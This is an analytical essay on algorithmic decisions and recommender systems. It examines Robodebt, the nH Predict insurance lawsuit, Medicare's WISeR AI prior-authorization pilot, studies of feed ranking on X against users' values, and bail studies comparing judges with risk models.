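The same article quotes Deanna Amato, whose circumstances closely matched the example. She had worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and then stopped working to study, but the department averaged her wages over the whole year. It also took her tax refund of about A$1,700 towards the supposed debt.

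People received letters requiring them to explain a discrepancy between two sets of figures. If they could not produce payslips, the department used the average. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by a financial regulator, the scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, so in 2016 a person might need payslips from a job they had left five years before. The department often added a 10% recovery fee and passed debts to private collectors. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme heard from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debt demands. Such testimony cannot establish how much the debts contributed to the deaths, but it shows how frightening the demands could be.

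The welfare economist Peter Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. In the same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. Other recipients could not rely on these rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The department continued to raise debts based solely on averaging until November 2019, when Amato's test case led the government to concede that her debt was unlawful.

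Once the government accepted that the method was wrong, it could correct the results in bulk. In May 2020 it announced that it would refund A$721 million for 470,000 debts. Later that year it settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation, shared among several hundred thousand people, so most received little more than their own money back.

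The Royal Commission reported in July 2023. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". Evidence from the inquiry helped lawyers reopen the question of compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

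### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Most of the facts in the Dutch and Australian cases come from completed inquiries. In the American lawsuit over nH Predict, no court has yet decided which side's account is true.

The suit concerns Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide public health insurance, mainly for Americans aged 65 and over. After a hospital stay, some patients need weeks of nursing or physiotherapy in a care facility, and the insurer decides how long to pay for it. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long similar patients stayed.

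Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) by the Estate of Gene B. Lokken and other plaintiffs, the insurer paid for his care from 1 July and stopped on 20 July. Its notice read: "More inpatient days at the skilled nursing facility are not medically necessary." His physiotherapist recorded paralysis or weakness. His appeals failed, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in the facility a year later. The total would come to roughly $150,000.

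In their complaint, the plaintiffs allege that nH Predict in effect made such decisions. They also allege that employees had to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days or risk dismissal, and that when patients or doctors asked for the nH Predict report, staff replied that it was proprietary. The plaintiffs make some of these claims "upon information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe the claims but do not know them first-hand.

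UnitedHealth Group denies that the software refuses anyone care. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool that estimates a patient's likely progress, length of stay and needs after discharge. Care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, can approve further care but cannot refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors. Only these doctors can refuse care, and the company maintains that they do so without relying on the prediction.

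Even on the company's own account, the prediction could affect when care is refused. Coordinators use it to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs care. If the software predicts 17 days, a coordinator may review the file on day 17, when a prediction of 30 days might have led to a later review. A doctor who never looked at the prediction could then refuse care earlier because of it. UnitedHealth replies in part that coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgement.

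A federal judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025, leaving only those based on the insurance contract. UnitedHealth had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The remaining question is whether they did, so the company could lose even if the software were highly accurate. It could also win despite many medically wrong refusals, provided that its staff made them.

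In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers intended, what savings the company expected when it bought naviHealth, and how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool. The *Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) also requires the company to name the staff who decided to end cover for 300 members of the proposed class. But UnitedHealth may withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind nH Predict, because the judge was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. The plaintiffs may therefore learn whether the company meant the software to replace doctors, but they may be unable to test whether its predictions were accurate.

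The order also cites a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase warrants scrutiny, but it cannot be attributed to the software alone because the company brought in a new contractor, new staff and new software at about the same time.

The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. A trial then would come more than four years after the suit began and more than five after Lokken's cover ended.

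### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The complaint alleges, upon information and belief, that more than 90% of refusals are reversed on appeal or by an administrative judge. Reports on the suit often describe this as the AI's "90% error rate". The complaint also cites a figure of over 80% for requests made before treatment. UnitedHealth Group denies these allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and suggests that the 90% figure may describe the whole market instead of its own plans.

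Even if the figure is correct, it describes only the refusals that someone challenged. Let *a* be the share of refusals that people appeal, *r* the share of appeals they win, and *u* the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong. If appeals always reach the right answer, then

error rate of all refusals = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

and appeals provide no direct evidence about *u*.

Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that Medicare Advantage insurers together refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. For every 1,000 refusals, about 120 were appealed and 96 reversed, while 880 were never reviewed. The error rate could therefore range from 9.6%, if all 880 were right, to 97.6%, if all were wrong.

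On the complaint's own figures, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, because people appeal only about 0.2% of refusals and 90% of those are reversed. The complaint took the 0.2% from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold on the marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate too high as an estimate for everyone who was refused. But someone who is very ill or has no family to help may give up on a good case. Some reversals follow from new medical records, so the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available. Even when the insurer was wrong, the software may not have caused the error.

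A high reversal rate is still worrying, because it means that most people who managed to appeal had been wrongly refused care. A company that saw such a rate would have good reason to re-examine the refusals that nobody appealed.

### Medicare's AI review programme

In January 2026 the US government began a similar experiment in traditional Medicare, the public scheme in which it pays medical bills directly. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, a pilot in six states, patients now need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Private technology companies review the requests, and the agency that runs Medicare invited them to use artificial intelligence.

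The AI companies' pay depends on requests that do not end in a paid claim, according to Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*. As safeguards, a human clinician must review every refusal, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

The second safeguard depends on how often patients appeal. If WISeR patients appealed and won as often as Medicare Advantage patients did in 2023, a company would lose its payment for about 10 of every 100 refusals. It could make many wrong refusals and lose little money unless the agency noticed and intervened.

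The public learned little about the programme at first. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for records in March and warned of unwarranted and even discriminatory delays and refusals (EFF, 2026). In June, Olsen (2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*) reported a first move in Congress to stop the programme. Two weeks later, Democrats wrote to the agency for more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

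The lawsuit produced about 1,000 pages in September. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, concludes from them that the programme caused widespread delays and refusals, and that patients were reportedly harmed. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* also describes such problems. EFF is a campaigning organisation and a party to the suit. A report of harm does not establish that the software was to blame, since delays may come from missing paperwork or too few staff.

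A second batch of records followed on 27 October, and Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, use it to argue for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government. The agency's own letters are the most telling documents. Hanson reports that between January and March the agency confronted four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals that it questioned. The agency was therefore supervising its contractors from early on, but patients and doctors could not read its concerns until seven to nine months later, and only because someone had sued.

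### Secrecy, proof, cost and incentives

The table compares the cases on four points. The entries on nH Predict follow the plaintiffs' account, which UnitedHealth disputes.

| Case | What people could not see | What they had to show | Cost of a challenge | Financial incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | The formula and its coding faults | That they needed more hours than their group allowed | A lawsuit, with less care in the meantime | Fewer hours cost the state less |
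| Netherlands | The risk score and its inputs | Every childcare cost and payment | Years of proceedings while in debt | The authority recovered whole benefits |
| Robodebt | The averaging, and official doubts about its legality | That they did not owe the debt | Finding old payslips | The government counted on recovered debts |
| nH Predict (alleged) | The predicted discharge date | That they still needed care | Paying for care, or going without | The insurer avoids paying for longer stays |
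| WISeR | The agency's concerns about contractors | That a procedure meets Medicare's rules | Delayed treatment | Contractors earn more when claims go unpaid |

Who can find a fault depends on what is kept secret. People could check a Robodebt demand themselves once they knew about the averaging. In Arkansas, publishing the intended formula would not have revealed that the vendor had installed another version, because someone had to compare the formula with the software. To measure the accuracy of a large learned model, outsiders would also need outcomes for many patients, which is why the code and data that UnitedHealth may withhold matter. Amy Monahan's *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (2026) reviews a proposal by the law professor Jennifer Oliva to require vendors to validate such systems before sale.

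A burden of proof does the most harm when the other side holds the evidence or the evidence no longer exists. The Australian government could have asked employers for wage records, but in effect it left recipients to disprove its estimate. Who bears the loss during a dispute also matters. The seven Arkansas plaintiffs kept their hours of care while their case continued, whereas Lokken's family paid month by month. A patient without savings would have had to leave the facility.

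Winning an individual appeal often changed little. Glennette Kell, another plaintiff in the UnitedHealth case, won hers on 27 September 2023, but the complaint alleges that the insurer had issued its next refusal the day before. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth usually avoids contesting appeals before an administrative judge, so that no case reaches the highest level. If true, this would resemble the Australian department's response to Carney's rulings, which was to give up a few cases and keep using the method. In Australia, averaging was stopped by a test case whose result the government could not confine to one person.

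In each case the deployer or its contractor could save or earn money by giving people less. This does not prove bad faith, since insurers and governments have a legitimate interest in not paying for unnecessary care, and UnitedHealth points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs. But a deployer may not notice its harsh mistakes unless the people affected complain, just as a lender never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. The people affected in these cases were often ill, poor or both.

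### How common such failures are

A single well-documented case can prove that a mechanism exists, such as that averaging income can turn truthful declarations into a debt. Cases also show how severe the consequences can be, and how long an institution can leave a fault uncorrected after people have pointed it out.

Case reports are a poor guide to how often algorithmic decisions go wrong. Dobbs and Amato became known because lawyers and journalists took an interest in unusually serious or clear mistakes. Systems that work well do not lead to royal commissions, so famous cases may make failures look more common than they are. Case reports also miss some failures, because a patient who accepts a wrong refusal and goes home leaves no court record.

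Case reports also rarely include a fair comparison with the earlier procedure. The nurses in Arkansas presumably made mistakes too, and two nurses might have given the same person different numbers of care hours. The litigation shows that the algorithm failed some people badly, but not whether it was worse on average than the nurses. Experiments are needed to test that, and to test whether human reviewers catch such errors.

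Robodebt is a partial exception. The department had applied a fixed rule and had records of everyone it had applied it to, so the government could count the affected debts once it admitted the fault. With a learned model or a clinical judgement, someone has to examine a random sample of decisions. For a 2022 report, reviewers for the inspector general of the US health department examined a sample of 250 refusals of advance approval issued by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers in one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13% of such refusals concerned care that met Medicare's coverage rules. The gap between 13% and the reversal rate of more than 80% shows how misleading appeals can be, although the figures come from different years. The sample covered all kinds of refusals, whether or not software was involved, so the error rate of refusals involving nH Predict is still unknown.

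## Measurements of social media feeds against users' stated values

To find out how well a social media feed serves its users, researchers have to compare it with something else, such as recent posts in date order or what the users say they want. They need a comparison because a feed doesn't issue refusals that a reviewer could sample and check. The choice of comparison largely determines what a study can show.

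### Ranked tweets and recent tweets

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose with those users would have seen in date order. They recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). Each user installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets of their ranked timeline while hiding the page from view. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed.

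The researchers then mixed all the tweets together in random order, and the users rated them. Users judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated how partisan the tweet was, whether it was hostile to the author's opponents, and how it affected their view of each side.

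The study reports its results in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the same measure varied in the chronological timelines. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents than the chronological ones, each by 0.24 SD. They left readers feeling worse about the other side by 0.17 SD and better about their own by 0.08 SD. Anger increased most, especially among political tweets.

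| Ranked minus chronological tweets, in SD | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Over all tweets, users slightly preferred what the ranking chose. Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones. Both can be true if the ranking does better on other subjects. Suppose 40% of tweets in each timeline are political, and users score every tweet from −1 (unwanted) to 1 (wanted). With invented averages:

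- Chronological: 0.4 × 0.30 for political tweets + 0.6 × 0.40 for the rest = 0.36
- Ranked: 0.4 × 0.20 for political tweets + 0.6 × 0.50 for the rest = 0.38

The ranked timeline does slightly better overall, even though its political tweets are worse, so the study does not show that people dislike ranked feeds in general.

Every user rated tweets from both timelines, so differences between users cannot explain the results. Whom people follow cannot fully explain them either, because the chronological tweets came from accounts the users followed and the ranked tweets were angrier. GPT-4 also rated the tweets' anger, partisanship and hostility, with broadly similar results, so users had probably not just misjudged the tweets' authors.

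The audit covered one platform at one point in time. Its participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were under 35, versus 33%) and more often Democrats (56% versus 43%). Rating twenty tweets one by one is also unlike scrolling past them, and a feeling recorded just after reading a tweet may not last.

### A timeline built from users' answers

Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to build a third timeline. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want to see them. They then kept the ten highest-scoring of the user's roughly twenty tweets, breaking ties at random.

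This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the ranked one, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two timelines.

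Asking people about tweets one at a time does not show what they would think of the whole feed. A person who wants less hostility in politics might be disappointed by a feed that is hostile in only one direction, even though it would match their answers about individual tweets.

The small pool may have made the problem worse. The ranking had selected about half the tweets for predicted engagement, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell greatly and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not increase. Users had rated the chosen tweets as highly as the ones they replaced, because the rule only chose between tweets with equal ratings.

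A platform might still worry about losing engagement. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile political posts further down the feed did not reduce how often users liked and shared posts, but they consider such early results far from conclusive.

### Nineteen values on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X about their general values in September and October 2024. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. They also collected each user's "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts the user follows, and "For You" feed, which is X's ranked selection. A language model trained on human ratings scored how strongly each post expressed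 each value.

The researchers then estimated how much more or less likely a post from the Following feed was to appear in For You if it expressed a given value. They call this amplification. For each person, they compared the order of the values by personal importance with their order by amplification, using a rank correlation. If no two values tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ [*n* × (*n*² − 1)]

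where *n* is the number of values. A result of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For example, suppose a user ranks four values as caring, tradition, pleasure and power, while the algorithm amplifies them in the order tradition, pleasure, power and caring. Caring differs by three places and the others by one each, so the squared differences add up to 12, and ρ = 1 − 72 ÷ 60 = −0.2.

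The values expressed in the Following feed matched people's own values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. The average correlation between people's own values and amplification was −0.150. The table gives the results by party.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
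| The same, in a replication | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Values users thought it amplified | +0.031 | +0.162 |
| Values in posts the user liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

The mismatch for Democrats appeared both times. For Republicans, the result was close to zero each time and changed sign, so there is only weak evidence that the algorithm works against their values. Users in both parties overestimated how closely the algorithm matched their values, as one might expect with an opaque system.

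A feed can still mostly reflect a user's values even when those values correlate negatively with amplification. Suppose a user values caring more than power, and their Following feed offers 600 posts that express caring and 200 that express power. If the algorithm selects 10% of the caring posts and 15% of the power posts, the user would see 60 posts about caring and 30 about power, so caring would still dominate despite its lower selection rate. The measure also leaves out the posts that For You adds from accounts the user does not follow.

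Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies may explain the mismatch. People like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to argue. According to code that X published in 2023, its formula may give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats reply to posts they object to, the system may learn to show them more such posts, which they then reply to.

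This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The figures on personal engagement come from 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of engagement events were replies, which would be about 65 replies across both parties. The researchers say that future work must test the mechanism causally. A news article from the research institute Stanford HAI, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), goes further and reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper's own figures for likes and reposts suggest the opposite.

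### What changes when people switch feeds

Neither audit can show whether a feed changes the people who use it, because neither assigned people to different feeds. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya did so in an experiment published in *Nature* in 2026. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), they randomly assigned about 5,000 active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks and surveyed them before and after.

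Participants whom the researchers switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed moved to the right on current issues, compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, to find the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and to express pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine. Their party identification did not change. Nature Asia reports that users assigned to the algorithmic feed also engaged more with the platform.

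Switching in the other direction, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, had no effect on political attitudes. The researchers found that the likely reason was whom people followed. The algorithm promoted posts by right-wing activists and demoted those of traditional news outlets, and users exposed to it began to follow the activists. They kept following them after turning the algorithm off, so the activists' posts also appeared in the chronological feed.

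This may help explain an earlier result that seemed to show ranking algorithms had no influence. Costa's *Does X's algorithm push politics right* describes a study, conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election, that turned off Facebook's algorithm and found no measurable effect on political attitudes. If an algorithm has already changed whom people follow, turning it off is a poor test of its influence. But Facebook and X differ in many ways, so the two results may have separate causes.

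It also complicates the audits described above, which treat the accounts a person follows as that person's deliberate choice. If the algorithm helped to choose those accounts, it has already influenced the chronological feed, and comparing the two feeds may understate its effect, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge.

A person's opinions can change, however, without departing from their values. Someone who cares about safety might see more posts about crime and come to think crime is a more urgent problem than healthcare, while still caring about safety as much as before. She may have learned something true. Newspapers, friends and campaigners also change people's minds, and people don't usually assume that each change goes against the person's values.

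Researchers would need further evidence to show that a feed had departed from a person's values, such as evidence that her new opinion rests on false claims or that she would reject it after learning how the feed had selected what she read. The demotion of news outlets is a reason to look for such evidence, but is not enough on its own. A stable opinion does not prove that a feed suits someone either, since people can keep their views and still regret the hours they spent being angry.

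Random assignment makes the experiment good evidence that X's algorithm caused the shift among people who switched to it. The experiment does not show that ranking by engagement always moves people to the right, because the effect could depend on which posts were popular on X and on other choices the company made in its formula.

### Letting users set the ranking

One remedy for a feed that ranks posts in ways its users don't want is to let them correct it. Many platforms offer a "show less" button or occasionally ask whether a post was interesting, but Milli and colleagues note that this feedback is scarce and engagement still dominates the ranking. The social network Bluesky lets users choose between feed algorithms.

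Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a more direct control, based on Schwartz's 19 values. A language model gives each post a score from 0 to 6 for each value. The user sets a weight for each value between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more). The post's rank then depends on

score = sum over the 19 values of (user's weight × post's score for that value)

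Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1 and power a weight of −0.5, and leaves the rest at zero. A post about volunteers at a food bank scores 4 for caring and 0 for power, so its total is 4. A politician's promise to protect families by crushing the opposition scores 5 for caring and 6 for power, so its total is 5 − 3 = 2, and it ranks below the food bank post. The user can see and change these weights, unlike those in a platform's own formula.

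The researchers tested whether users could recognise feeds ranked by their values. In the first experiment, 141 people compared two unlabelled feeds made from their own X posts. One was in X's order, and the other ranked posts by a value that the person had rated highly in a questionnaire. Participants correctly identified which feed contained more content reflecting that value in 76.1% of trials. In the second experiment, 250 people used sliders to set the weights themselves, and later identified the feed that used their settings in 63.4% of trials. The figure was 72.6% for those who had changed one slider and 61.5% for those who had changed several.

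People who guessed would be right half the time. If people either recognise the feed or guess, the share of trials in which they recognise it is twice the share of correct answers, minus one. That share is about 52% in the first experiment and 27% in the second. So the controls had a noticeable effect, but in most trials of the second experiment people may not have recognised the result of their own settings.

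People may recognise a feed without being better off with it. The experiments did not follow slider users over several weeks, so they cannot show whether users would be more satisfied or would keep their settings. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the order of posts in the feeds users made with the sliders and the order in X's feeds (0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1), and conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The low correlation shows that the sliders produced a different feed, but not which feed users would prefer, since sorting the posts by length might well give a correlation near zero too.

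Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the settings correlated moderately with their personal values, at 0.39 on average. Someone can value achievement and not want to read about other people's promotions, or value tolerance and still want to know what intolerant people are saying. A feed that departs from a person's general values may therefore be closer to what that person wants to read than the correlations Epstein and colleagues found on X suggest.

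Setting nineteen sliders is also a lot of work. Some participants with access to all of them complained of too many options, while others disliked being limited to a few. A platform could instead set the weights from a questionnaire, but it would again be guessing what the user wants from the feed.

### Designing a feed for someone else

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, young adults built feeds by hand and took a survey. In the survey, they first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but had not engaged with them more while scrolling. One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then receiving many similar ones.

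The final sample was 20 people aged 19 to 24. Each chose one of three invented characters: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They selected posts for that character from a set of 15 and put them in order, then compared the result with the same posts ranked by total engagement. Their feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top. The feeds also resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly assembled feeds did, which suggests that participants were avoiding some of the most engaging posts.

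These feeds mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement ranking did, which seems to contradict the one-sided timelines that Milli and colleagues obtained from users' answers. But the researchers in this study deliberately included sources from both sides among the 15 posts, and it may be easier to choose a balanced feed for a fictional person than for oneself.

The study cannot show how common the gap between words and behaviour is, because the researchers excluded the four people who showed no gap, to interview only those who did. Since everyone worked from the same 15 posts, another set might have produced a smaller difference from the engagement ranking.

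A feed built on values may therefore still only echo its user. Epstein told Stanford HAI that the team's browser extension, which re-ranks feeds by self-stated values, was no cure-all and might do little more than echo personal tastes. The article also mentions algorithms that would look for posts expressing values shared by opposing groups. Such a system might reduce the echo, but someone other than the user would have chosen its goal, and some users would not want it.

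### A reminder to sleep that kept people awake

A platform can also use its recommender to promote messages meant to benefit its users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied such a campaign, which ran on a large Chinese short-video platform in spring 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds, telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed.

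For a randomly chosen 10% of its users, the platform boosted these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. by adding a fixed amount to their ranking scores, so that a clip just below the cut-off would appear. Each user's boost ended once a clip had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

During the campaign, the boosted group's late-night use was 14.75% higher and its total use 2.18% higher. Only 18.5% of the boosted group had received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. If the whole effect came from the additional people who received reminders, their late-night use rose by about 93%. Eight weeks later, the boosted group's late-night use was still 3.6% higher, but the difference in total use had disappeared.

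Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. In their explanation, these users responded when the campaign's boost showed them a celebrity, and the system updated its estimate of their tastes. In the following weeks, it recommended more videos in related categories such as games, anime and sport, and fewer about cars, books and farming.

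The random assignment makes it very likely that the boost caused the extra use, and people who never opened the app at night were unaffected, as expected. Why the boost had this effect is less certain. The share of games in the boosted group's recommendations rose only from 3.92% to about 4.07%. On a feed of 400 videos a day, that is roughly four more games videos for each extra person reached, which seems small compared with a near-doubling of late-night use. Users also watched a larger share of what the system recommended in almost every category. Either better recommendations or a celebrity putting people in the mood for entertainment could have caused that.

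Luo and colleagues describe the later feeds as better matched to users' underlying preferences, but they infer this from what people watched at three in the morning, the kind of behaviour the campaign itself treated as a problem. The usage data cannot show whether a viewer was glad to discover new videos or, like the nurse with the late episodes, wished they had gone to sleep.

The experiment still suggests a risk in adding a well-meant feature to a system that maximises engagement. The feature gives the system new information about what holds people's attention, and the system may use that information to increase engagement. A one-week trial of value sliders could miss the same effect if the platform kept learning from what people clicked in their re-ranked feeds.

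### What personalised recommendations add

A fair assessment of recommenders also has to count how they help people find things. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much Netflix's system adds to viewing. It fits a model to the choices of two million American users among about 7,000 titles. The model separates how likely a person is to watch a title without a recommendation from how much a recommendation raises that likelihood. The study then simulates replacing the current system with simpler ones.

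If engagement under the current system is set at 100, the estimates are:

- 96 with the method that Netflix used about ten years earlier, which fills in a table of users and titles
- 88 with the most popular titles recommended to everyone
- 84 with titles recommended at random

The researchers attribute about six times as much of the difference in viewing to matching titles to the right people as to simply putting a title on the screen. Titles with a sizeable but specific following gain the most. A viewer who enjoys a Danish political drama they would never have searched for has benefited from being profiled.

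The figures come from simulations, although the researchers checked the model against an experiment that randomly varied which kinds of titles users saw. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with the experiment's results. Netflix employed five of the six researchers and paid the sixth as a contractor.

The study's main limitation is that it measures engagement. Its model counts at most one title per person per day, so it would not count a second episode watched on impulse. In this respect, it is a better guide to deliberate choice than hours of use. But it still counts a film someone regrets watching the same as one they remember for years. Zielnicki and colleagues expect higher retention to also reflect greater benefit to consumers, but they decline to make precise claims about the recommendations' value to users.

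An earlier experiment did ask people how they felt about their recommendations. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with those based on what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed reading it more. But they felt the second kind was a better use of their time, and said they would be more willing to pay for the service and use it again. If Netflix's viewers are similar, a system could leave them better off even if engagement fell by a few points.

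## Studies comparing human, machine and combined decisions

Defendants and benefit claimants can't opt out of a decision the way someone can close a social media app, so it matters whether they would fare better with a human, a machine, or a human reviewing a machine. Case reports rarely allow that comparison, but researchers have often made it for bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial.

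### Bail decisions by judges and by a model

In the best-known comparison, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used records of several hundred thousand defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict from a defendant's file what the defendant would do if released. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so "crime" in the main results means failing to appear.

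Such a model is hard to evaluate because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are stricter than others, so the researchers relied on these two facts. In a hypothetical example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 similar cases.

- The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 90 fail to appear.
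- The strict judge releases 800, of whom 76 fail to appear.
- The model ranks the lenient judge's 900 by risk and picks the riskiest 100 to jail. The records show that 30 of those 100 failed to appear, which leaves 60 failures among the other 800.

The strict judge and the model have now each released 800 people, with 76 failures for the judge and 60 for the model. These are all observed outcomes. But the method can only add people to a lenient judge's list of detainees, so it cannot show what would happen if the model freed someone whom every judge would jail. To estimate the effect of a complete switch, the researchers had to use data on released defendants with similar files to infer how jailed defendants would have behaved.

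"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that following the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The second figure matters more to defendants because it means that, at best, about 42 of every 100 people whom judges jailed could have been released.

One objection is that judges may pursue goals that are not built into the model. For example, a judge who fears that a man will attack his partner might jail him even though he is certain to return to court. The researchers checked some of these goals. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. They could not check goals that are not recorded, such as keeping a parent with her children. The study also assumes that judges would follow the model's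 recommendations, but judges often don't follow such recommendations.

### Judges who can overrule a score

In many American courts, judges now see a risk score and may overrule it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied these overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants, so a judge did not look worse just for being lenient.

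On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen whom to overrule at random. The remaining 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. The law in this city lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, which weakens the objection that judges have other goals, though a judge might pursue them anyway.

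Good and bad judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, and did so for defendants with similar files. The good judges seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the bad judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The bad judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant was accused of a serious violent crime while on release. Angelova and colleagues describe this evidence as suggestive. If it is right, a reviewer improves on a machine by using relevant information the machine lacks, such as why a borrower missed two payments.

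*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai, 2024) reports a trial that randomly gave a judge a risk score's recommendations or withheld them in real cases. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or a language model would have made them less accurate.

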